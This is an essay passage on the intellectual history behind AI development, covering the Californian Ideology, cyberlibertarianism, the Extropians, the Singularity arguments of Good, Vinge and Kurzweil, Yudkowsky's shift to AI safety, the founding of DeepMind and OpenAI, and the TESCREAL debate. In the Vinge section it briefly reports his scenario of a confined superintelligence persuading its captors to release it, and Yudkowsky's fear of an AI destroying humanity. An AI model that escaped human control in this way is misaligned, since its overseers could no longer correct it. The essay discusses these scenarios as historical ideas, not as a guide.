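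Gary Kamiya, who agreed with much of the essay, ridiculed this part in *Salon* as academic Marxism. Barbrook and Cameron cited no AI researcher who had such a motive, and many researchers were simply curious about how minds work. Their claim about labour does not depend on anyone's motive, but it is partly out of date because AI now does some of the inventing and building that they reserved for people, such as writing software. They also presented the Golem as a loyal slave, although in several versions of the legend it runs out of control, which is closer to what worried AI researchers describe today.

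Barbrook and Cameron looked to France for an alternative. In the early 1980s the state telephone company launched Minitel, a national computer network, and gave away the terminals. New networks struggle to grow because nobody wants to join until others have, but the free terminals put Minitel in millions of households, which gave businesses and community groups a reason to offer services. Barbrook first went online with Minitel, through a friend's community radio station in Paris, and in 1984 he used it to book seats on a high-speed train. In his introduction to the 2015 reissue, quoted in Nexa's *Richard Barbrook with Andy Cameron, The Internet Revolution*, he recalls that at the beginning of the 1990s France was the only country where people outside universities could easily get online.

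Minitel then lost to the internet, and France Télécom closed it in 2012. Its terminals could do little besides display text, and new services had to fit a system that one company controlled. Barbrook told Schneider that Europe might have taken "a different path" if it had extended Minitel across the continent, but that it would have been very hard to get the national telephone monopolies to cooperate. Franco Berardi, a left-wing Italian writer, wrote in *Mute* in 1996 that Europe's technological backwardness made its state intervention a poor model.

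Still, Minitel lost to another public project. The Pentagon paid for the research that produced the internet's protocols, and the World Wide Web came from CERN, a physics laboratory in Geneva that European governments fund. The internet won largely because anybody could attach a computer or a service to it without asking. This comparison supports the case for open networks but not the case for keeping public money out of technology.

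### Rossetto's reply and the essay's later reputation

Rossetto replied in *Mute* with "19th Century Nostrums are not Solutions to 21st Century Problems", which accused Barbrook and Cameron of "a profound ignorance of how technology actually diffuses through society". He argued that rich enthusiasts buy new devices first, while they are expensive, and that their money pays for the factories and improvements that later make the devices cheap enough for everyone. On this view, the gap between information-rich and information-poor that troubled Barbrook and Cameron is a stage on the way to general access, and a government that taxes the early buyers or forces companies to serve everybody at once will make the poor wait longer for it.

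He also argued that high taxes had left Europeans with less to spend on technology, and that companies such as Siemens and Philips had joined with bureaucrats to pour public money into huge projects that were "almost without exception, disasters". Barbrook and Cameron wanted a European mixed economy, but had said little about what it would consist of. His objection was powerful in 1996, because Europe had no equivalent of Intel or Microsoft, and Minitel was a success that no other country had managed to copy on the same scale.

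Much of Rossetto's account holds up. Computers and connections did become cheap, and most American households got online without a national scheme to hand out terminals. Dyson and colleagues had already noted in 1994 that companies were giving away network software that had cost $50 two years before. Chip prices also fell as Rossetto described, except that the early buyer who paid the high price was the American government. And European governments had at least one large success while he was writing. In the late 1980s, they and their telephone companies had agreed on GSM, the digital standard that most of the world's mobile phones came to use.

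Even if Rossetto's mechanism is right, waiting may also do more harm with a network than with other goods. In *Information Inequality and Network Externalities*, DiMaggio and Cohen compared American households' adoption of television from 1948 to 1957 with their adoption of the internet from 1994 to 2002. They used the economists' idea of a network externality, the extra value that each new user gives to those who have already joined. A family without a television in 1950 missed some programmes, but once employers advertise and friends make plans online, a family without the internet is worse off than before anyone had it.

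Polaine reads Rossetto's anger as a sign that the essay had touched his "darkest fears", but this does not answer Rossetto's argument about prices. He thinks Kaplan's criticism has held up better, particularly of the essay's closing manifesto. Pearce, a game designer who knew Cameron, wrote the friendliest reply. According to Hepp and colleagues, she accepted the essay's diagnosis but thought it had missed the "tremendous personal risk" that people in small companies took, and how freely they taught one another what they had just learned.

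Some of the people the essay criticised later accepted its label. Kevin Kelly, whom the essay names as a promoter of the ideology, wrote on his website in *The California Ideology* that he had at first thought it imaginary but had "become more sympathetic to its reality". Marc Andreessen went further, telling the *New York Times* that the ideology "was real and correct", as quoted in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025). The publisher of the 2015 reissue said that the corporate takeover of the internet and the exposure of mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) had vindicated Barbrook and Cameron. The takeover does support their argument, but the surveillance supports their opponents at least as well, since Dyson and colleagues had warned in 1994 against the "clipper chip", a device that would have let the government read encrypted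 messages.

Barbrook saw the ideology starting again in crypto and AI. In 2023 he told Schneider that writing apps had become "just another job", and that the old mixture of "hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs" was now forming in those two fields. Gilder's career fits what Barbrook said about crypto. His book *Life After Google* promoted blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies. The reviewer for *boundary 2* thought the technology could not do what Gilder promised, but reported that the book was a hit with conservatives and that the investor Peter Thiel was a fan.

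The half about AI is harder to reconcile with Barbrook's comments on self-driving cars in the same conversation. He denied that they had anything to do with the Californian Ideology, because they need so much computing power that only a big corporation can build them, whereas the ideology belongs to the stage when a few techies and hippies are trying things out in a room. That reasoning would also exclude the leading AI companies, with their enormous data centres. Schneider suggested that the ideology's real strength is making a big corporate project look like something else. Barbrook agreed that this was "the next step", and remarked that Jeff Bezos, who came from Wall Street and had investors, started Amazon in a garage because Apple had started in one.

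### From manifesto to law

In the early 1990s the internet was so hard to reach that it could feel like another country. Streeter (2022) recalls in *Moment of Wired* that to send an email from one university network to another, a user had to put the address in quotation marks and add an obscure code in front of it. People who mastered such things entered what he calls "a secret world". John Perry Barlow, a former Wyoming rancher who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, was already well known in it. He had worked on an election campaign for the Republican Dick Cheney and had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online.

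On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. Part of it, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online or display it where they could see it. Barlow, who was at the World Economic Forum in Davos, complained to his friends that people could now face a $250,000 penalty for swearing on the internet, and decided "to dump some tea in the virtual harbor". In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He argued that governments had never obtained the consent of people online and had no means of enforcing their laws on people who were present only as minds. Those people, he wrote, would write their own social contract and live by the Golden Rule. The text spread rapidly, according to Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive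 Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*.

Barlow's declaration proved wrong about the power of states within a few years. He had conceded that states still ruled people's bodies, and a state can enforce its laws online by arresting users or fining the companies that own the cables. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching its auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and Yahoo soon banned such items from its auctions. When asked about his optimism in 2004, Barlow said that "we all get older and smarter" (Crick, 2017, *21st anniversary of "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace"*). The EFF joined the American Civil Liberties Union and others in a lawsuit against the law that had provoked him, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the law's ban on indecency because it violated the First Amendment.

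The Declaration and the Magna Carta disagree about property, though they are often grouped together. Barlow told governments that their legal concepts of property "do not apply to us", and he attacked industries that claimed to own speech. Dyson and colleagues called the definition of property rights perhaps the most urgent task of government information policy. Yet they quoted Barlow with approval on copyright, and they borrowed the "Jeffersonian vision" of two of his EFF colleagues, who wanted a network open to all if it was "properly constructed and regulated". This mix of disagreement and borrowing is better evidence of the unstable union that Barbrook and Cameron described than the evidence they collected themselves.

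Section 230, another provision of the Act that Barlow denounced, helped internet companies more than any manifesto did. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, as a newspaper would be, because it moderated its message boards. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Two members of Congress, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to reverse this. It bars treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post there, and it also protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. It overrides conflicting state laws but does not affect federal criminal law or copyright. The Supreme Court's 1997 decision left it in force. Companies could then carry posts from millions of strangers without having a lawyer read each one, and people whom those posts defamed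 usually had no claim against the company.

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Ira Magaziner led the work of 18 agencies on it and consulted many companies. He was no libertarian, and had earlier designed Clinton's failed plan for national health insurance. *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter, reported that he described the framework as a commitment by government not to act. The administration acknowledged that public money had helped to start the internet, but said that the private sector had driven its expansion and "must continue to lead". It therefore accepted Barbrook and Cameron's history of the internet but still reached the libertarian conclusion. The summary in *Electronic Commerce Initiative* asked governments to encourage industry to regulate itself, even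 where some collective action was necessary.

Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to let the framework's principles guide their future actions, but the framework was not a statute (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). In 1998 Congress passed laws that suspended new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, made breaking digital copy protection an offence, and required websites to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. The federal government thus regulated some parts of the internet and left others alone, and the copyright industry got much of what Barlow had feared.

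### Winner, Borsook and Golumbia

Langdon Winner, a political theorist who studies technology, gave the outlook its best-known academic name, cyberlibertarianism, in "Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community" (1997). He described it as a combination of the belief that technology dictates the future, extreme individualism, free-market economics and the hope that community and democracy would somehow result. His sharpest criticism was that texts such as the Magna Carta talk about the freedom of individuals and then claim the same freedom for enormous companies. The Magna Carta opens with the rights of the lone hacker, for example, and ends by asking regulators to let the cable and telephone industries, two of the country's largest, combine.

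Winner also doubted that people who gather online by shared interest form communities. In a town, people have obligations to neighbours they did not choose, and they learn to live with disagreement because moving away is hard. Dyson and colleagues had welcomed "electronic neighborhoods" for the same feature that worried Winner, arguing that people with different goals have less to fight over. Both views are partly right. An isolated gay teenager in a small town may find online the first people who do not despise him, and he benefits because it is easy to leave one community for another. But a country can't settle disagreements over taxes or war by having people move to another online group.

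Paulina Borsook had written for *Wired* before she published *Cyberselfish* in 2000. She distinguished "ravers", who had inherited the counterculture's dislike of authority, from "gilders", named after George Gilder, who admired business and conventional morality. She mainly accused the engineers around her of ingratitude, because they had benefited from public universities and research money yet spoke of government with contempt. Her account relies on anecdotes and people she knew, so it is more useful for its description of how people behaved than for statistics, but unlike Barbrook and Cameron she had observed this culture firsthand.

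David Golumbia made the most sweeping case in *Cyberlibertarianism*, published in 2024 after his death. He argued that the doctrine has its strongest hold on people who do not consider themselves right-wing. In his account, campaigners for free software, strong encryption and an open internet, including the EFF, taught the public to see almost any law about digital technology as censorship, and companies then used the same reasoning against rules on privacy, labour and monopoly.

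There is evidence for part of Golumbia's argument. The Technology Liberation Front post *Two Declarations of Independence* (2008) recommended Barlow's text as "a stirring call against regulation" while Congress and regulators were debating net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The proposed rule would have restrained telephone and cable companies, so a protest against censorship had become an argument for leaving those companies alone. But the EFF later campaigned for net neutrality, which shows a limit of Golumbia's argument, because the EFF and the blog drew opposite conclusions from the same ideas. The EFF also sues the NSA over surveillance, and it is not serving business just because businesses also dislike the state. Treating every objection to a bad internet law as right-wing would leave nobody a way to oppose one.

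### The 1990s as a precedent for AI

Opponents of strict AI regulation often cite these years as evidence for their position. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has written for the Technology Liberation Front, has long recommended the 1997 framework as the model for new technologies, including AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, promised an AI bill in the spirit of what Clinton and Congress had done in the early years of the internet. Opponents of strict regulation argue that America and Europe both had educated people and capital, but America chose lighter rules than Europe, and the world's largest internet companies are American. This argument has extra appeal in Washington because a Democratic president and a Republican Congress made the American policy together.

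The timing and the result are real, but the comparison doesn't show what caused the result. America also had a single large market, most of the world's venture capital and decades of Pentagon research. Its rules weren't uniformly light, either. Federal regulators had long required telephone companies to carry calls to any number, including a dial-up internet provider's, and had exempted those providers from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. Thousands of small internet providers could do business because the government restrained the large telephone companies whose wires they used.

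Section 230 probably mattered to companies that publish what their users write, and it is the strongest part of the precedent. But it transfers poorly to AI, because it protects a service from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot composes its own. Both Cox and Wyden have said they did not write the law to cover such output. The Clinton framework transfers more easily as a general attitude, but the administration was thinking about online shopping, where a bad or missing rule could be fixed a few years later. Whether the same patience is safe with AI depends on how fast and how badly AI could go wrong, and the experience of the 1990s offers either side almost no evidence about that.

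## Extropians, the Singularity and the first companies built to create general AI, 1988 to 2015

In Los Angeles, a small group who called themselves Extropians discussed machines more intelligent than any human. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California for his doctorate, and his friend Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and set up the Extropy Institute a few years later. A reporter from The Observer (1995) found the group crammed into an apartment in Culver City and described it as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. For More, the word covered intelligence, energy, vitality and opportunity, and he explained in *Principles of Extropy* (2004) that it was a metaphor, not a real force.

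### More's principles

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) listed five. "Boundless Expansion" meant more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, the settlement of space and the removal of every political, cultural and biological limit on what a person can become. "Self-Transformation" meant that Extropians should start by improving themselves, through critical thinking, drugs that sharpen the mind and eventually computers joined to the brain. More also told them to stop complaining and act ("Dynamic Optimism") and predicted that people would merge with their machines ("Intelligent Technology"). The fifth principle, "Spontaneous Order", was Hayek's idea of order without a planner.

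*Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991) presented spontaneous order as a constraint on transhumanists, who were planning enormous changes and had a duty to think about proper limits. By 1996 More was using the idea mainly against the state. He repeated Hayek's argument that no group of experts could understand and control a whole economy, though Hayek had still wanted a state. More wrote that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a network of independent agents coordinated by the market. He had told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that private ownership of the air would help to protect it, and that Extropians cared about the environment because they expected to live in it for a very long time.

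More's reading list, which shows some of the sources of these ideas, included Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and a book by Alvin Toffler alongside works on nanotechnology, robots and freezing the dead. Proponents of the Californian Ideology had promised individuals power over governments and big organisations, and More extended that promise to power over ageing and death.

He also revised his views. More (2000) recalled that some people disliked "Boundless Expansion" because it sounded as if Extropians wanted to "pave over the universe". In September 1996 a subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list told More and others that "Spontaneous Order" made him think of complexity theory and evolution, while Extropians seemed to mean a kind of society. More planned for a time to replace the term with "Self-Ownership". In the version he published as *The Extropian Principles* (1998), the two principles became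 "Perpetual Progress" and "Open Society". He now favoured the rule of law, allowed for many kinds of open society and wrote that Extropians did not pursue technology for its own sake.

More believed progress needed people who would work for it and defend it, so he was not a strict determinist. Dyson and colleagues had announced that the new age would arrive whatever anyone thought of it, but More warned that this kind of faith makes people passive.

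### The case against precaution

In 2004 the Extropy Institute held a conference on the precautionary principle, which More considered the main threat to progress. In the strong form he quoted, the principle requires measures against a possible harm even before scientists have established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More replied that this rule counts the dangers of acting and ignores those of doing nothing. A society that had always followed it would have no chlorinated water, X-rays or electricity. His alternative put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, who would have to show that a harm was both likely and severe, account for the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and keep any restriction in proportion to the danger. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was among the conference's keynote participants,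 and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, supported the event. Kevin Kelly later took up More's principle on his blog, The Technium.

More was right that delay can kill people, for instance when a good medicine arrives late, but he was less fair to his opponents. He paraphrased the precautionary principle as a ban on anything not proved harmless. But the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which he also quoted, only rules out using uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes the choice more evenly, as one between fixing problems along the way and resolving them before acting.

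More's rules conflict when applied to advanced AI. He ranked proven threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, which would put an AI catastrophe near the bottom. But he also ranked irreversible harms above temporary ones, and dangers to human life above other dangers, which would put it at the top. He recommended "learning by acting", which is possible when a pesticide makes some people ill but not when a mistake kills everyone.

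### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Extropians took this possibility seriously because of an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good also made an economic argument, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes. Once somebody had spent, say, $100 million on one good enough machine, it could do the expensive design work for its successors, so the world would quickly go from having no very good machines to having a great many.

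Both sides of the later dispute could cite Good. He began his article by writing that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. But he said it would be the last invention people need to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer in San Diego, turned Good's argument into a forecast. He presented it at a NASA symposium in March 1993 and published a slightly changed version in *Whole Earth Review*, Stewart Brand's old magazine. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might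 come from AI, large networks, people closely linked to computers, or biology. Such minds would drive progress much faster than people can and create still more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge called this the Singularity, because beyond it "our models must be discarded".

He thought no one could prevent it, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that passing laws against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also did not expect people to control the result. A confined mind that thought a million times faster than its captors would have years of its own time to persuade them to release it. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build more dangerous machines without them. He considered human extinction possible, and thought other outcomes might be more frightening.

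Vinge's claim about competition has probably influenced the AI industry more than anything else in his essay. It gives a country or company good reason to think that stopping alone would achieve little. But it doesn't show that countries and companies could never agree to stop together, particularly if the technology needs equipment that few factories can make. Vinge himself thought people had some influence over how the Singularity would happen. He compared it to an avalanche that somebody sets off and might be able to set off in a better place.

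Kurzweil gave the idea its largest audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Vinge had described a sudden break, but Kurzweil based his forecast on long-term exponential trends. He argued that information technology keeps improving this way because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that when one technology reaches its limits another takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045, with people merging with their machines. Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, objected that understanding a mind gets harder the further researchers go, which he called the "complexity brake". Another problem is that Kurzweil's curves measure how many calculations a dollar buys, and that number can rise without a matching rise in intelligence. Still, his date of 2029 seemed eccentric in 2005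 but no longer does.

### Does the explosion follow?

Good's premise, that a clever enough machine can design a better one, isn't enough to produce an explosion. Suppose intelligence can be scored and the first machine scores 1. If every generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the fiftieth successor scores about 117. The philosopher David Chalmers relied on a similar pattern of growth when he defended the argument. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), his proof assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the opposite case. If the first gain is 0.5 and each later gain is half the one before, the score never reaches 2, even though every machine designs a better one.

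Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, wrote the same uncertainty into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = effort put into improvement ÷ resistance to improvement

He called the effort "optimization power" and the resistance "recalcitrance". Once an AI does its own research, the effort grows with its intelligence. If resistance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If resistance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two cancel out and intelligence rises in a straight line. The formula shows what people disagree about but doesn't settle the disagreement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) gives the possibility of linear growth as a reason to doubt the explosion, while accepting that it doesn't rule one out.

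The time each generation takes also matters. If every generation takes two years, fifty of them take a century, but if the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number will fit into four years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, since a faster computer may only produce the same thoughts sooner. Vinge had made this point by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

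Some of Vinge's readers doubted that the future would be as hard to predict as he said. One contributor to *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, which the economist Robin Hanson put on his website, thought that people might use general principles such as selection and evolution to predict a few things about far greater minds without understanding those minds.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismissed Good's hypothesis of an intelligence explosion because no system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Eleven months later, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) discussed systems that had become better at making improvements over a few generations. It found that these gains do not yet establish lasting acceleration, because returns may diminish, and limited computing power and the effort of checking each change may slow progress. Good's hypothesis remains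 unconfirmed, but sceptics can no longer argue that no system has taken the first steps towards such an explosion.

### The mailing list and Eliezer Yudkowsky

From 1991 Extropians argued about all this on their mailing list. Several subscribers later became known for other work. Wei Dai and Nick Szabo proposed forerunners of Bitcoin, and in 2009 Hal Finney received the first Bitcoin payment. Hanson developed betting markets as a way to forecast events. Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The list gave people with odd interests a place to find one another and test their ideas, though it probably was not the reason for these later achievements, and most subscribers did nothing as notable.

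Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the Extropians as a teenager. He had left school after the eighth grade and come across the idea of the Singularity in one of Vinge's books at sixteen. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", he complained that 150,000 people died every day and argued that none of those deaths was necessary. If a superintelligence could end disease, poverty and ageing, every day of delay meant more deaths. He also feared weapons made with nanotechnology and hoped that AI would arrive before them.

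He saw few arguments against this. By his later account, he reasoned that if there was a real right and wrong, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it, and if there was none, nobody had anything to lose. So he wanted the Singularity as soon as possible. At one time he predicted it for 2025, according to Globaia. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who funded much of its early work. Its purpose was to write a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it passed human intelligence.

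Yudkowsky changed his mind over about three years, a process he described in a series of blog posts in 2008. At first he conceded only that a machine might not discover morality for itself, so he should work out how to give it good goals as a fallback. In 2001 the institute published his long design for such a machine, *Creating Friendly AI*. While working on this fallback, he came to think that it was the whole problem. He began to picture an AI as a process that steers the world towards whatever goal it has. More intelligence would make it steer better but would not by itself make it choose a goal that people liked. It might destroy humanity without malice, because it had another use for the matter people are made of. He concluded that if his original plan had worked, it could have killed everyone.

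The institute stopped trying to build a superintelligence quickly and began to study how anyone could build one safely. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky has since given up hope that researchers will solve the problem in time. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful models, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

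Yudkowsky still believed that machines could far exceed people, that this might happen soon and fast, and that it would settle the future of the species. He dropped only the belief that great intelligence brings good conduct. Without that belief, his reasons for hurry became reasons for care, since a machine able to abolish death for everyone could also kill everyone. People who want speed today often share his other premises, but either think the danger is small or trust engineers to handle it as they go. Yudkowsky's change of mind doesn't settle who is right about the danger, but it explains why the two camps understand each other so well and why each finds the other so dangerous.

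### The Singularity Summit, DeepMind and OpenAI

Yudkowsky's warnings helped start the race he was warning against. Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, began donating to Yudkowsky's institute in the mid-2000s and eventually gave it more than $1 million. In 2006 Thiel, Kurzweil and the institute launched the Singularity Summit at Stanford, an annual conference that ran until 2012 and brought believers together with scientists and investors.

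Shane Legg, a mathematician from New Zealand, came out of the same circles. He had worked at an AI start-up run by Ben Goertzel, a regular of the Extropian scene, and had suggested "artificial general intelligence" to him as a book title. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In London he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy who also wanted to build general AI. In August 2010 both men spoke at the Summit, and Hassabis started a conversation about chess with Thiel at a party at Thiel's house, to interest him in their plan. Yudkowsky had helped introduce them. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind that year, and Thiel's venture firm became its first large investor. Elon Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who funded Yudkowsky's institute.

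DeepMind's founders acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky started in 2009, Legg named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought the company in 2014, for a reported £400 million, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use.

The sale alarmed Musk. He had read *Superintelligence* and was telling people that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also distrusted Google's chief executive, Larry Page. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued with Musk at a party, defending digital minds as the next step in evolution and accusing Musk of favouring his own species. If Tegmark's account is accurate, Page's view of humanity's place was close to Nick Land's, but much more optimistic.

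Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, shared some of the alarm. In a blog post of February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he then proposed that governments regulate it. In May he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In June Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and "use it for individual empowerment", with safety as a leading requirement.

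These emails follow Vinge's reasoning that if a ban only ensures that somebody else develops the technology first, a worried person should try to be first. The remedy is closer to the Californian Ideology, since Altman thought the future would be safest if AI's power were distributed among individuals. OpenAI's founders kept both ideas when they announced the organisation on 11 December 2015. They wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and spread as widely as was safe, and they set OpenAI up as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return.

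OpenAI's backers, including Musk, Altman and Thiel, had committed $1 billion, according to the announcement. Musk had urged the others to name a figure far above $100 million to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI's commitment to openness was also weaker than it looked. In January 2016, after someone had sent the founders an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex on the danger of giving such a technology to everyone, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

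In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but the historical evidence supports his claim about DeepMind and makes the others believable.

The ideas best explain why people founded these companies when they did. DeepMind had no product in 2010, and most academics thought general AI a disreputable goal, so an investor looking only for a quick profit had better choices. The ideas explain less about why the companies succeeded. Sutskever came from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, which had shown in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and the Extropians did not influence that work. Rivalry also mattered. Altman and Musk wanted to beat Google, and their fear of what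 Google might do is hard to separate from an ordinary wish to win.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres built a theory of the whole industry around this network. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity and want to bring it about. Cosmists hope to spread through the universe and re-engineer it, and rationalists are the community that formed around LessWrong to improve human reasoning. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, said at an event that the acronym began as a convenience, because whenever the two mentioned somebody like Bostrom, they had to list his ties to nearly all of these movements.

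According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, followed reporting on who funded what, and drew on histories of eugenics. Their first main claim is that the TESCREAL movements form a single bundle, with common ancestors, overlapping membership and the same hopes of paradise and fears of doom, and that this bundle drives the race to general AI. Their second is that the bundle descends from eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to control who had children, and Gebru and Torres describe a second wave, from the 1990s, that hoped to improve people directly through technology. They add that a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe, because nobody can design adequate tests for it, and that talk of extinction lets companies escape blame for harm they are doing now.

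Their evidence for shared people and money is good, as the founding of DeepMind shows. On eugenics, they point out that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They cite messages from 1996 in which prominent Extropians ranked races by intelligence. In one, Bostrom called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a slur. He apologised in 2023. They also cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a trial scoring system at the Centre for Effective Altruism that would have deducted points for an average IQ.

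This evidence supports accusing particular people of racism and some of their colleagues of an unhealthy interest in IQ, but it doesn't show that the wish to build general AI comes from eugenics. Good and Vinge based their arguments on computers and said nothing about who should have children. Nor does an idea's connection to eugenics make it wrong. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, helped to invent the statistics of correlation, which scientists rightly still use. Gebru and Torres note that in 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people have more children, among threats to humanity. This example is weaker than it sounds, because he said in the same passage that measured IQ was rising and that other developments would make the issue irrelevant long before it mattered.

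Ozy Brennan made the fullest reply in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives, but both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will shape the future. Republicans and Democrats likewise share beliefs that would astonish a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind an argument as a creed that every participant holds. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many donate money to prevent malaria. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, one of the groups the label covers.

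Brennan also thinks the philosophy matters less than Torres supposes. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years can find that alarming without caring about trillions of future people. The disagreement is then about whether the danger is real, and studying the history of the people who believe in it can't settle that. This seems right about the risk, but Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that they were asking who started the race and why.

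On that question, the thesis is stronger for the first companies than for the industry as a whole. Torres argues in *TESCREAL* that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". That describes some of what Legg and Yudkowsky hoped for, but it leaves out the shareholders, customers and governments who joined later, most of whom had never heard of Extropians. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's view that accelerationists and effective altruists have nearly identical visions of the future. Grouping them together hides the difference that matters most for policy, because the two camps give legislators opposite advice on whether to restrain AI development now.

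The acronym has nonetheless become part of a wider quarrel among AI researchers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers who study present harms use the acronym to deny the moral legitimacy of work on future harms. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) builds on the acronym to argue that the humanity these movements promise to save does not include Black people.

Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, calls the common belief an ideology of technological salvation in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He says it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, is profitable because it justifies endless growth, and offers an escape from death. He spends much of the book on whether the promised futures are possible, arguing that exponential trends such as Kurzweil's always run into limits, that Mars would be a terrible place to live, and that nobody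 knows how to copy a mind into a computer. These objections are stronger than criticism of the movement's origins, because they would still count if every believer had an impeccable past. But each has to be judged separately, since superintelligence may be possible even if a city on Mars is not.

In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) compares the believers to alchemists. He recalls that Emperor Rudolf II squandered public money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone, and sees general AI as the latest means to the dream of being rich and young for ever. He is right that the dream is old and still attracts rich patrons. But the comparison suits the hope of immortality better than the hope of general AI, because Rudolf's alchemists never made any gold, while DeepMind and OpenAI have built machines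 that do a good deal of intellectual work.

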